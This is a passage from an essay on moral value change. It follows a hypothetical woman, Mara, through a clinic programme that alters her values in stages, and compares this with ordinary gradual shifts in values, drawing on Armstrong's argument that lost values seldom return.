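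Armstrong explains why a lost value seldom returns. He imagines someone trying to reconcile a belief in preserving human cultures with a belief in individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult, and dropping one is much easier. The person's remaining values then give them no reason to bring it back. He adds that people usually stop revising their morality when it is consistent and they feel no urge to change it, a test that doesn't refer to the values they started with. So if Mara reaches stage six and feels that everything fits together, she may have resolved her conflicts or merely lost one side of them.

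The clinic could make returning the default. Each stage would wear off after a month, and Mara could renew it only after spending some time back as her earlier self. She would return whether or not she wanted to. This is similar to consulting the Parkinson's patient with his stimulation switched off, except that Mara would remember what the other state was like.

This would make reversibility much more useful, but it would have drawbacks. The Mara who had come to love helping strangers might dread losing that love at the end of the month. If she begged the clinic not to let the change wear off, it would have to choose between her wishes and those of the earlier Mara, who had made the arrangement. Mara would also judge every renewal by her original values, so the arrangement would again protect those values. And some changes cannot wear off. For example, Mara could not unlearn what she had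 discovered about people's lives.

### Ordinary moral growth

People's values also change by small steps outside clinics. A young lawyer who wants to defend the poor takes a job at a large firm to pay off her debts, then accepts a promotion, then buys a house near a good school. At 50 she may care mostly about her firm and her family. She chose each step, but nobody asked her at 25 whether she agreed to become this person. A racist who befriends one person of a race he dislikes, and then another, may change just as gradually, and the result would have disgusted his younger self.

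Few people would want a fixed limit on such changes. Suppose Mara had set herself the 80 per cent rule at 18 and then changed by 1 per cent a year. She would have reached the limit at 40, and the rule would have barred her from changing the values she now hopes to protect any further.

But ordinary growth is not always improvement. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that most people in the West no longer honour their ancestors, although doing so is roughly consistent with their other values. The commenter's explanation is that honouring them takes effort and the ancestors do not demand it. If that is right, the value faded because people neglected it, not because they discovered it was mistaken. Mara could lose her music in the same way, even if no clinic were involved.

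Still, everyday life has some protections that the programme lacks. Mara's friends, her church and her work push her in different directions, so some of their effects cancel out. Most of the people around her are not changing in the same way at the same time, and they will tell her if she becomes unbearable. Change is also usually slow. Another participant in the same discussion suggested that events should move no faster than people's opinions of them, so that a society more or less gets what it wants at each moment even as it turns into something else. The clinic could follow this advice by leaving months between stages and encouraging Mara to spend them with her family.

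The clinic would still need Mara's permission, because it would be deliberately changing her. Nobody has to ask for her consent to the whole course of her life, since nobody is directing it. But the clinic chooses what each stage will do and the order of the stages, so it shares responsibility for where they lead, even if she agrees to every one.
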